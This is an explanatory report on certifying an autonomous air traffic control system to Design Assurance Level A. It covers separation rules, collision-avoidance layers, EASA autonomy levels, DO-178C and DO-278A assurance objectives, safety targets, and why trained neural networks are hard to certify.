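# Certifying autonomous air traffic control to Design Assurance Level A

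## What would an autonomous air traffic control system do, and what is Level A?

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them along their routes. Human controllers do this mostly by radio, with each controller or small team responsible for a block of airspace called a sector. An autonomous system would do the same work with no controller at the console. Design Assurance Level A is the strictest of five grades, A to E, that set how rigorously a manufacturer must develop and check an aircraft function. Aviation authorities reserve it for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft. No autonomous air traffic control system is in service, so engineers and regulators have yet to settle whether one could meet Level A or its equivalent for ground systems.

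### The controller's task

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the job as trainees learn it at NATS, the company that runs most air traffic control in the United Kingdom. Before a flight enters a sector, that sector's controller agrees with the neighbouring sector on the point and level at which it will arrive, and makes a similar agreement for its exit. The controller must then guide the aircraft from the agreed entry to the agreed exit while keeping it inside the sector and away from other aircraft. In the basic course, aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so two aircraft may pass over the same spot at the same moment if their heights differ by at least 1,000 feet.

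Carvell and colleagues illustrate the work with two aircraft on converging paths, BAW123 and AEU666. BAW123 needs to climb through AEU666's level. The controller projects both paths forward and sees that at some point the aircraft will be less than 5 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. This predicted loss of separation is called a conflict.

The controller then chooses an instruction. One option is to let BAW123 climb only to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666. This is immediately safe, but it leaves BAW123 below the level it wants and perhaps below the level promised to the next sector. Another is to turn AEU666 so that it passes behind BAW123, which can then climb freely while AEU666 flies a few extra miles. The better choice depends on how fast each aircraft climbs, what other aircraft are nearby and what the controller has agreed with neighbouring sectors.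 Much of a controller's skill is in making this choice, which is hard to reduce to a formula.

The controller gives the chosen instruction by radio in standard wording. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration, FAA (2026), prescribes that wording in an order "for use by persons providing air traffic control services", which does not obviously cover a machine. The pilot reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for a wrong number or the wrong aircraft answering. The controller then monitors the aircraft, because the pilot may still turn incorrectly after a correct readback. Finally, the controller passes the aircraft to the next sector at the agreed point, and the pilot changes frequency.

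A controller may have little time to do all this. If two jets fly straight at each other at 450 knots each, they close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If the controller notices the conflict when they are 60 miles apart, they will breach the 5-mile minimum in 3 minutes and 40 seconds and meet only 20 seconds later. Most conflicts involve gentler angles and leave more time.

Instructors at NATS therefore teach trainees to do more than the minimum, by leaving aircraft on paths that will stay separated even if no further instruction follows. This habit would be useful in an autonomous system because, if the system stopped working, aircraft already cleared in this way would remain safe for some time. It would not protect them if the system kept working but issued wrong instructions.

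People still make these decisions. According to Carvell and colleagues, as of January 2026 the tools in operation around the world identified possible conflicts and predicted flight paths, but none automated the controller's choice of what to do. They considered the closest attempt to be ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype not yet in operation. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes trials at London Heathrow and Singapore Changi in which a system called Aimee watches aircraft through panoramic cameras and alerts the controller to possible conflicts. The controller still decides what to do, though Aimee's developers hope that it may one day take such decisions itself.

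An autonomous system would also need a way to talk to pilots. The research agents that Carvell and colleagues assessed send their instructions to a simulator through a software interface, so the assessment doesn't test radio phraseology. Controllers and pilots already exchange some routine messages as text over data link, but a system without human controllers would also have to handle garbled calls and unexpected requests.

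### The layers that prevent collisions

The controller is one of several protections against collision, each of which acts at a different time before a possible collision. Flow planners act first, often hours ahead. They limit how many flights enter a busy sector and hold some on the ground, so that no controller faces more traffic than a person can manage. The controller acts next, on a scale of minutes. A ground conflict alert backs up the controller with software that compares radar tracks and sounds a warning when two aircraft are about to come too close. This kind of alert is a safety net, an independent last-resort function for when normal control has failed.

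The next safety net is on board. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, works without any help from the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio units that reply with the aircraft's altitude, and it measures distance from the delay of each reply. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time to the closest approach:

time remaining ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

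When that time drops below a threshold, TCAS first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger persists, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, between about 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots follow the TCAS instruction even if a controller has just given them a different one, and TCAS would have to take precedence over an automated controller too.

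James Kuchar of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory told Scientific American that TCAS is "extremely successful but also very rigid" and tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, which is more common now than when engineers designed the system in the 1980s. Its successor, ACAS X, is meant to reduce those alarms and can also direct aircraft sideways. Developers have tested it on millions of simulated near misses.

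The last safeguard is pilots watching for other aircraft. This helps at low speed in clear weather, but much less when another aircraft is approaching at 15 miles a minute, or at night against city lights.

All of these layers can fail at once. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Scientific American reports that controllers in the tower saw warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds beforehand and tried to notify both aircraft. The collision happened a few hundred feet above the ground, below the height at which TCAS issues its orders. The accident is better evidence about timing than about the need for automation, though it is sometimes used to argue for automation. A correct warning does little if a controller has only 20 seconds to interpret it, tell the pilots and have them act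 on it.

Removing the controller also changes the ground conflict alert, which exists to warn a person. With nobody at the console, the alert would have to trigger another automated function or go directly to the cockpit. TCAS and the pilots would remain, but neither can keep a whole sector in order as a controller does.

### What "autonomous" means

"Autonomous" can describe anything from a display that helps controllers to a system that works without them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) provides a more exact scale in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which sorts systems by how much authority the human keeps. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

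| EASA level | What the system does | Authority of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the human to choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision; the human can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the human can override it when safety requires, upon an alert | Limited |
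| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None |

For BAW123 and AEU666, a Level 1A tool highlights the conflict, and a 1B tool proposes the turn or the lower climb. At 2A, the controller chooses the turn and the system transmits it. At 2B, the system chooses and transmits instructions while the controller monitors and can stop any of them. At 3A, a person who may be responsible for several sectors steps in when an alarm sounds, and at 3B no one steps in. This report covers Level 3, mainly 3B.

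The level describes the most a system can do, and it does not change during operation. A system that ran unsupervised only on quiet nights would therefore count as 3B at all times. Applicants who are unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

EASA's 2024 paper gives guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and only for systems that contain a machine-learning model. It would not cover a controller built entirely from hand-written rules, however autonomous it was. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue, which was open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal explores Level 3 for the first time and extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, meaning systems based on logic and explicit knowledge. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation directors in September also lists a Level 0, for automation that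 processes information without any link to decisions.

Europe's plans call for less autonomy than EASA's level 3B. SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, uses a scale of automation levels separate from EASA's. On that scale, SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* puts European operations at level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035 and, in certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045. At SESAR's level 4, the system runs by itself while a human "safeguarder" oversees it, and it proposes a return to a lower level when it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for. This resembles EASA's level 3A.

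### Failure conditions and Level A

To certify an aircraft, engineers first ask what would happen to it and the people in it if a function stopped or misbehaved. They call each such outcome a failure condition. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, its August 2024 guidance for large aircraft, ranks these conditions by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class. Industry guidelines that the FAA recognises, ARP 4754 for aircraft systems and DO-178 for software, define the level of rigour required for each class.

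| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or much higher crew workload | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
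| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA explains as not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. This means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regardless of probability, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure, so the loss of two backup computers that share a power supply may count as one failure.

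The billion has a surprisingly rough origin. In the 1960s the British authority that certified Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It set a target of 10⁻⁷ for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most one hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

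10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of one hundred is assumed rather than measured. The FAA has kept the probability limit because aircraft designed to meet it, along with the fail-safe rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA also warns that meeting the limit is not enough where experience suggests that the failure can happen, and that the probability values are not accident-rate goals.

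The target probability applies to the failure condition of the whole system, so a function can meet it even if its individual parts do not. If a function has two independent hardware channels, and each fails with probability 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. That meets the target, although neither channel comes near it alone. But if both channels run the same program and it contains a mistake, an input that makes one fail will also make the other fail, so their probabilities can't be multiplied.

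Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present from the first day and causes a failure only when certain circumstances arise, so safety assessments give software no failure rate. In the usual practice, as EASA describes it, only hardware fails randomly, and the probability calculation covers the reliability of the computer and its inputs but not the code. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It relies instead on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more of it where the consequences are worse. "Level A" describes how people developed and checked a program, but it is often misread as meaning that the program fails once in a billion hours.

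People are not assigned failure rates either. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, but it lets a designer count on a pilot's corrective action if the pilot will get a clear indication, recognise it and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. By the same test, the designer of a Level 3A control system could count on its human safeguard only if that person could understand an unfamiliar traffic situation in the minutes or seconds left. The designer of a 3B system could not count on a human safeguard at all.

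The aircraft criterion is hard to apply to a control centre because it is measured per flight hour. The FAA divides the expected number of occurrences by the flying hours of all aircraft of the type, but a control centre has no flying hours of its own. If it handles twenty aircraft at any moment, each hour of its operation covers twenty flight hours, and one event per billion flight hours becomes one per 50 million hours of operation. This allows twenty times as many events as a limit of one per billion hours of operation, even though a single fault in the centre could endanger all twenty aircraft. Design Assurance Levels were also written for equipment on board aircraft, and ground software has its own standards and grades.

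## Which standard covers ground systems, and would this one be placed at the top level?

The main standard for air traffic software on the ground is DO-278A. The American standards body RTCA released it in December 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-109A. It has six assurance levels, from AL 1 (strictest) to AL 6. The FAA also uses the aircraft term "DAL" when it buys ground systems, and European providers also use a separate scheme of four software assurance levels, SWAL 1 to SWAL 4.

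EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 concept paper that contains the autonomy scale, matches the top five grades of DO-278A with the other two schemes. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, matches those grades with the severity of a failure and adds the bottom row.

| Worst effect of a failure | Aircraft | DO-278A | European scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | DAL A | AL 1 | SWAL 1 |
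| Hazardous | DAL B | AL 2 | – |
| Major | DAL C | AL 3 | SWAL 2 |
| – | – | AL 4 | SWAL 3 |
| Minor | DAL D | AL 5 | SWAL 4 |
| No safety effect | DAL E | AL 6 | – |

Practitioners disagree about the lower rows. Rapita Systems, another toolmaker, puts minor failures at AL 4, but its top row is the same. "Level A" for a control centre therefore means AL 1 or SWAL 1.

Under DO-278A, the level depends on the severity of the failure that the software could contribute to. Under ED-153, the EUROCAE guideline that defines the SWALs, it also depends on how likely a software failure is to lead to that outcome, so the level can be lower if a controller would usually catch the error.

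### What DO-278A changes

Most of DO-278A repeats DO-178C, the current edition of the aircraft software standard. The largest differences concern software that someone else has already written. According to LDRA's *DO-278A and DO-178C are more or less the same thing, aren't they*, ground-system developers and authorities are more willing than those in avionics to accept proven products, even those not developed to DO-278A. The same outlook led to AL 4, for ground systems where AL 3 would be too strict and AL 5 too lenient.

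A control centre runs on commercial operating systems, databases and network equipment, whose makers rarely keep the records that an aviation authority expects. DO-278A lets an applicant fill some of the gaps with other evidence, such as service experience or extra testing.

The FAA's *Safety Risk Management* (2020) warns about relying on a product's good record. A very reliable component can still make a system unsafe, because its reliability figure doesn't account for how it interacts with everything around it. The FAA therefore wants the supplier to provide either a complete description of the component's outward behaviour or an analysis showing that the design protects against hazardous behaviour. Few makers of general-purpose operating systems could provide either, so such a product would be hard to use in an AL 1 system even if it rarely crashed.

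### Who approves what

An aircraft manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design and covers every aircraft built to it. In air traffic control, the authority mainly approves a change to a working service, which includes the equipment, the staff, the procedures and the particular airspace. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, points out in its *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005) that losing surveillance for five minutes has a completely different effect over an ocean than in the dense traffic around a large airport. Approval at one centre would therefore not carry over automatically to the next.

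In the European Union, Regulation 2017/373 governs these changes. The air navigation service provider notifies its authority, usually a national one, and prepares a safety assessment. The authority decides whether to review the change. If it does, the provider may not put the change into service until the authority approves it.

Two regulations from 2023 made the approval of ground equipment more like that of aircraft. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA certifies equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots or helps controllers keep aircraft apart. Other equipment needs only a declaration or statement of compliance. Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of companies that design or make the equipment. An autonomous controller would therefore need EASA to certify the product and, in practice, the authority to approve its use in a given sector.

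EASA's AI rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists all three regulations and the controller licensing rules for amendment. EASA will base that work on its 2024 concept paper, which covers only up to Level 2, so the first amendments may not provide for a system without a controller. The United Kingdom kept 2017/373 in national law when it left the EU, but the 2023 regulations do not apply there.

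In the United States, the FAA runs air traffic control and buys most of the equipment, so it approves its own systems. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2022) divides the decision among four parties. The programme office decides whether the developer has met the contract, a resources council decides on funding, a designated official accepts the remaining risk, and the safety office confirms that the system meets its safety requirements. Any of the four can stop a deployment, and a separate oversight office in the agency reviews some of the safety documents. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, has to convince an authority that did not order the product.

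### Two hazards, with and without a controller

To find the level for a ground function, the FAA has engineers list the hazards the function could cause and judge each by its worst credible effect. The most severe hazard sets the level. Engineers then consider whether the system's architecture justifies a lower level before assigning levels to each piece of software and hardware. The FAA judges severity by the effect on aircraft and disregards the effect on controllers' workload.

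EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4, has a more concrete severity scale. It also bases severity on the worst credible effect.

| Class | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | A collision, a flight into the ground or a total loss of flight control |
| 2 | Less than half the separation minimum, with neither crew nor controller fully in control; or an abrupt manoeuvre to avoid a collision |
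| 3 | Less than half the minimum, but with the situation under control; or more than half, without full control |
| 4 | A small loss of separation under full control, or more work for the controller or crew |
| 5 | No immediate effect on safety |

EUROCONTROL treats class 1 as the equivalent of "catastrophic" in aircraft certification. Classes 2 and 3 correspond only roughly to "hazardous" and "major".

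Suppose an automated system wrongly clears BAW123 to climb through AEU666's level while the two aircraft converge. The instruction is correctly worded, so the pilot reads it back accurately and starts to climb. If a controller is supervising, they may notice the climb or hear the conflict alert and turn one of the aircraft. In a bad but credible case, the controller reacts late and the aircraft pass at less than half the separation minimum, which is a class 2 outcome and suggests AL 2.

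Without a controller, the software that contains the error would also have to find it. Nothing on the ground will correct the climb unless the designer adds a separate monitor. EUROCONTROL's 2005 explanation reserves class 1 for situations in which the whole air traffic system can no longer affect the outcome and only chance decides whether the aircraft collide. Leaving TCAS aside for the moment, this situation qualifies, so the function belongs at AL 1.

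If the control service fails altogether, a controller who has followed the traffic can take over by radio and ask neighbouring sectors to stop sending aircraft. Some aircraft may still come closer together than they should, which suggests class 3.

With no controller, the aircraft continue on their last instructions, and the result depends on how long the failure lasts. If two jets are flying head-on at the same level, 90 miles apart and closing at 15 miles a minute, they breach the 5-mile minimum after 5 minutes and 40 seconds unless the system turns one of them. A 30-second interruption only delays the turn, but a ten-minute one leaves them on a collision course with nobody to separate them. On an ocean route where every aircraft already has a clear path, the same ten minutes might do no harm.

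| Hazard in a busy sector | Controller present | No controller |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clearance, not noticed | Class 2, about AL 2 | Class 1, AL 1 |
| Control lost for ten minutes | Class 3, about AL 3 | Class 1, AL 1 |

Another assessor could move some of these entries by a class, and EUROCONTROL accepts that such ratings always involve some subjective judgement. The direction of the change is much less open to dispute, because a person at the console is a mitigation in both cases, and removing that person removes the mitigation even if the software stays the same. The controller also absorbs small faults, many of which appear in class 4 as extra work. With nobody there to do that work, the automation must cope with the fault or the aircraft lose separation.

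### Safety targets per flight hour

Besides grading severity, regulators have set limits on how often air traffic control may contribute to an accident. The best-known European limit, a 2001 EUROCONTROL requirement, allows air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ commercial aircraft accidents per flight hour. A contribution is direct if the accident would not have happened without the air traffic event.

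EUROCONTROL gives the same limit per flight, 2.31 × 10⁻⁸, which implies an average flight of about an hour and a half. At ten million flights a year, roughly Europe's traffic, the limit allows about one such accident every four years.

According to EUROCONTROL, experts set the number by judging what contribution would be acceptable and then checking their answer against 20 years of accidents. They also allowed for growth in traffic, since a constant rate per hour would mean more accidents each year as flying increased. They set no figure for classes 2 to 5 because they had too little reliable data.

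The limit covers the whole air traffic system, including its people and procedures, and a single hazard may use only part of it. EUROCONTROL warned that somebody could "unscrupulously" divide the system into many parts and let each use the full allowance. The provider has to share out the total, often with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine. If it assumed one hundred hazards that could each cause an accident, and gave them equal shares, the limit for each would be:

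1.55 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 100 = 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour

This is about six times stricter than the 10⁻⁹ allowed for a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft, and it depends just as heavily on an assumed count of one hundred. For a centre that handles twenty aircraft at a time, the figure is 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or one accident from that hazard in about 320 million hours.

The EU no longer imposes a single figure of this kind. Under Regulation 2017/373, which has applied since January 2020, the provider sets safety criteria for each change and justifies them to the authority. The criteria may be a numerical risk or another measure related to risk. Normally the service must be at least as safe after the change as before. Providers that want numbers can still derive them with EUROCAE's ED-125, which EUROCONTROL's *Risk Classification Scheme* guidance relies on. The guidance allows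 limits per flight hour, per operational hour or per sector, so a provider must check the unit before comparing two targets.

An autonomous system's safety would usually be compared with that of the service run by human controllers before it. Human controllers cause so few accidents that a provider could hardly show equal safety by counting accidents alone. The provider would need to compare more frequent events, such as losses of separation, and argue that these predict collisions equally well for both kinds of controller. That argument could fail if the machine made fewer small errors than people but occasionally made a much larger one.

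ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has a narrower target for en-route collisions. When its planners decide how far apart aircraft and routes must be, they use a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each of three dimensions (sideways, along the route and vertical), counting a collision between two aircraft as two accidents. The three targets add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is very close to EUROCONTROL's figure, but EUROCONTROL's also includes collisions on the ground and flights into terrain.

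### Do TCAS and the pilots lower the level?

An applicant could object that TCAS would normally prevent a wrong clearance from ending in a collision. The wording of ESARR 4 gives this objection some support. In EUROCONTROL's table, class 1 applies when no independent means of recovery, including flight crew procedures, "can reasonably be expected to prevent the accident". EUROCONTROL also defines the air traffic system to include equipment on board aircraft.

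Under EUROCONTROL's 2005 explanation, assessors are to count the weaknesses of the other protections as well as their benefits, and national regulators may decide whether safety nets count as mitigations at all. ICAO's procedures are stricter about TCAS. Controllers must give the same service to aircraft with and without airborne collision avoidance, and may not take the equipment into account when separating traffic. An automated controller that relied on TCAS to correct its mistakes would break that principle.

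EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) deals with the related case of alerts on the ground. A provider may not use such an alert as the only mitigation for a hazard, or cite it to lower a hazard's severity. The service must remain tolerably safe when the alert fails. Whether an alert can be one mitigation among several is less clear, because the policy allows it but the commentary beneath states that safety nets "should not be mitigation means". The policy covers ground systems, so it does not bind TCAS directly. The reason for it still applies to TCAS, because a last resort that handles routine errors has no backup when it fails.

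Brooker (2004), in *Why the Eurocontrol Safety Regulation Commission Policy on Safety Nets and Risk...*, called an earlier policy invalid and irrational because it required providers to show that they met the safety target without help from safety nets. There is a good argument for his view. EUROCONTROL checked its target against past accidents, and safety nets were already preventing collisions in some of those years, so the policy compared a forecast that excluded safety nets with a history that included them. The 2010 policy that replaced it partly addresses this point by letting providers count the effect of ground safety nets when calculating the level of safety actually achieved.

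The dispute is easier to settle if we separate severity from frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that TCAS and the pilots prevent nine out of ten collisions that would otherwise follow a wrong clearance. If the regulator accepted that figure, the system could issue such clearances ten times as often and still meet the same accident target. The tenth case would still be a collision, so the severity would remain class 1 and the software AL 1.

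The European SWAL scheme bases its levels partly on likelihood, so an applicant might argue for a lower level, SWAL 2, which corresponds only to DAL C. A regulator would have good reason to refuse, because the lower level would depend entirely on equipment the provider does not control and on pilots reacting correctly within seconds. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots on the 737 MAX.

In busy airspace, the function that chooses and issues clearances would most likely belong at AL 1. Functions that only record data or display it to maintenance staff could be assigned lower levels. If the clearance function used a trained model to choose clearances, it would fall in the range where EASA does not yet accept machine learning.

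### Levels of existing ground systems

Suppliers and authorities seldom publish the assurance levels of individual ground systems, so it is hard to tell whether any system now in service is at AL 1. Many have no assurance level; the FAA acknowledges that developers built many ground systems under general software engineering standards or their own best practices. When the agency modifies one of these systems, the programme office must compare the original development process with DO-278A and plan how to make up for any shortfall.

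The severity rules roughly indicate where familiar systems would fall. A conflict alert should be below the top level, because controllers must be able to keep aircraft apart without it. Even so, EUROCONTROL advises regulators to treat introducing a ground safety net as a class 1 or 2 change and to require formal acceptance. A flight data processor, which distributes flight plans and agreed flight levels to each sector, mostly causes extra work when it stops. It could do more harm by showing a plausible but wrong flight level, although a controller can compare that level with the radar and ask the pilot.

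Landing aids are the most likely candidates for AL 1. ICAO's standards allow roughly two undetected guidance errors in ten million satellite-guided approaches when the pilot must see the runway from about 200 feet. That rate is close to the hazardous class, which suggests AL 2. The limit is stricter for radio-beam systems that guide automatic landings in fog, at about one false signal in two billion landings, because the crew may see nothing until the wheels are almost on the runway. A satellite system built for the same landings would have a catastrophic failure condition and would therefore need AL 1.

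Such a system would still have a simpler job than an automated controller. It calculates corrections to a signal, and if its monitor detects a fault, it can stop transmitting and the crew can climb away and try again. If an automated controller shut itself down when it detected a fault, every aircraft in the sector would be left without further instructions.

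## What does Level A demand of software, and can a learned controller meet it?

DO-178C requires the developer of Level A software to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them "with independence", meaning that the person who checks an item did not write it. DO-278A repeats most of these objectives for ground systems at AL 1. Each objective states something the developer must show, such as that the source code complies with the detailed requirements, but leaves the method open.

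| Level | Objectives | Number needing independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

At Level D, a developer mainly shows that the finished program meets its top-level requirements. From Level C upwards, the developer must also justify the design and the code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires an independent checker for twelve more objectives.

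### From requirements to tested code

The developer starts with high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do. For example, an automated controller might be required to clear an aircraft to climb only if it predicts that the aircraft will stay at least 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically from all others. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. For this clearance, they would specify how far ahead to predict, how to allow for wind and what to do if another aircraft's altitude is missing.

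The developer then records traces, which link each high-level requirement to its low-level requirements, the code that implements them and the tests that check them. Reviewers follow the links down to check that every requirement has code and tests, and up to check that every line of code serves a requirement. Suppose a reviewer finds a line that ignores conflicts below 2,000 feet, which a programmer added to stop false alarms near an airport. No requirement covers it. The developer must either delete the line or write a requirement to justify it, and safety engineers must then assess how the new requirement could affect safety.

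Reviewers compare each layer with the one above it, and at Level A independent reviewers must do much of this work. Reviewers also check that the program always finishes its calculations in time, since a correct instruction to turn is useless after the aircraft have passed each other.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements, because tests written from the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer did. Some tests use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a missing altitude, a position that jumps 40 miles between radar updates, or more aircraft than the design allows. DO-178C requires evidence that the program responds correctly to both.

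Throughout, the developer keeps everything under version control, including the compiler and the test results, so that someone could rebuild exactly the same program years later. The developer also records a decision on every reported problem and repeats the affected checks after every change.

A tool needs its own approval, called qualification, if the developer relies on its output without checking it. A tool that measures test coverage typically needs qualification, because nobody would notice if it overstated the coverage. Developers rarely qualify a compiler, since they test the program it produces. At Level A, they must also account for any machine code the compiler adds that does not trace to the source code.

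### How much of the code the tests must exercise

After running the tests, the developer measures structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's result by itself.

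Take a rule that lets the system clear BAW123 to climb past AEU666. It has three conditions:

- H: the aircraft will stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally.
- V: the aircraft will stay at least 1,000 feet apart vertically.
- D: the position data is up to date.

The system may issue the clearance if (H or V) and D. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

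| Test | H | V | D | Clearance allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | False | True | No |
| 3 | False | True | True | Yes |
| 4 | True | False | False | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in H, tests 2 and 3 only in V, and tests 1 and 4 only in D, and the result changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, even though they never vary V or D. MC/DC needs fewer tests than trying every combination, and the difference grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions needs about 11 tests for MC/DC, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

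MC/DC can still miss a mistake in a rule this small. Suppose the programmer forgets the brackets, so the rule becomes H or (V and D). The program would allow a climb on outdated positions whenever H was true. Test 4 exposes the error. But the tester could have shown the effect of D differently, by replacing test 4 with one in which H is false, V is true and D is false. That set also achieves full MC/DC, and the faulty program passes every test in it.

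Coverage can also miss wrong numbers. If the programmer typed 4 miles instead of 5, tests at 8 and 2 miles would cover the condition and pass, but a test at 4.9 miles would fail. Coverage also can't find a requirement that nobody wrote, such as a larger gap behind a heavy aircraft. This is why DO-178C combines coverage with reviews, traces and tests at the limits of each requirement.

DO-178C requires tests of every requirement and of the code's structure, but not of every input, which would be impossible. A sector with twenty aircraft, each described by five numbers that can take a hundred values, would have 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, possible states. Engineers can manage with a few thousand tests because they can read ordinary code. If the code treats all distances above 5 miles the same way, tests at 5.1 and 60 miles can reasonably represent every distance between them.

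### Why trained weights do not fit

A learned controller gives engineers no such grounds for treating one test as representative of others. In a neural network, each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common version with two inputs is:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

The program repeats this calculation for every neuron, so its code may be only a few dozen lines long. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from training. If w₁ changed from 0.8 to −0.8, the system might turn BAW123 left instead of right, although the code and its coverage would stay the same.

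In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aircraft and equipment makers, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. The coverage measure that separates Level A from Level B for ordinary code therefore reveals almost nothing about a network.

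A network's weights seem to fit DO-178C's category of "parameter data item", which is a file of values that changes how a program behaves without changing its code, such as a table of aircraft climb rates. The developer must verify this file too. An engineer can look up the right value for a climb rate, but no requirement determines what an individual weight should be, so a reviewer would have nothing to compare it with.

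The developer could treat the whole trained model as the detailed design and trace the code to it, because an engineer can check that the program multiplies by the weights the training produced. But according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning, that low-level design, which the machine develops, does not trace directly to functional needs.

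A neural network whose weights no longer change, running on fixed hardware and software, can produce the same output every time it receives the same input, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are not random. Writers on the subject nevertheless often blame the gap on a lack of determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) goes too far in arguing that DO-178C's tracing assumes the same input always produces the same output, and that a neural network breaks this assumption. The difficulty is that nobody can derive the network's behaviour from its requirements, even if that behaviour is repeatable. An EASA research report quoted in the same paper says that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

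In ordinary software, a wrong output reveals a mistake that the developer should correct, but a learned model will give some wrong outputs even if the developer does everything right. SAE International and EUROCAE treat the safety of learned models as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted error. At Level C, an authority may be able to agree on such a threshold. At Level A, the safety assessment would need a rate for wrong clearances from the model, and that rate would have to be extremely small. The assessment gives ordinary software no failure rate.

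Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite demonstrations of conventional methods applied to learned functions up to DAL C for selected uses, including a system that recognises runway signs. They write that these methods are not sufficient at higher levels.

### Learning assurance, step by step

For learned models, EASA uses learning assurance, which moves much of the checking from the code to the data and the training. The developer must show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it also works on inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests rising on the right. EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, making a W.

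The work begins with the operational design domain, which for a learned controller would include the shape of the sector, the number and types of aircraft, the weather, the quality of the radar data and how often pilots fail to follow instructions. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's proposed third issue, EASA calls this domain a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot show which rule produced an instruction but can show that the situation was within the declared limits. Those limits are hard to draw for air traffic because twenty aircraft may each have an ordinary speed, height and heading and still form an arrangement that never occurred in the data.

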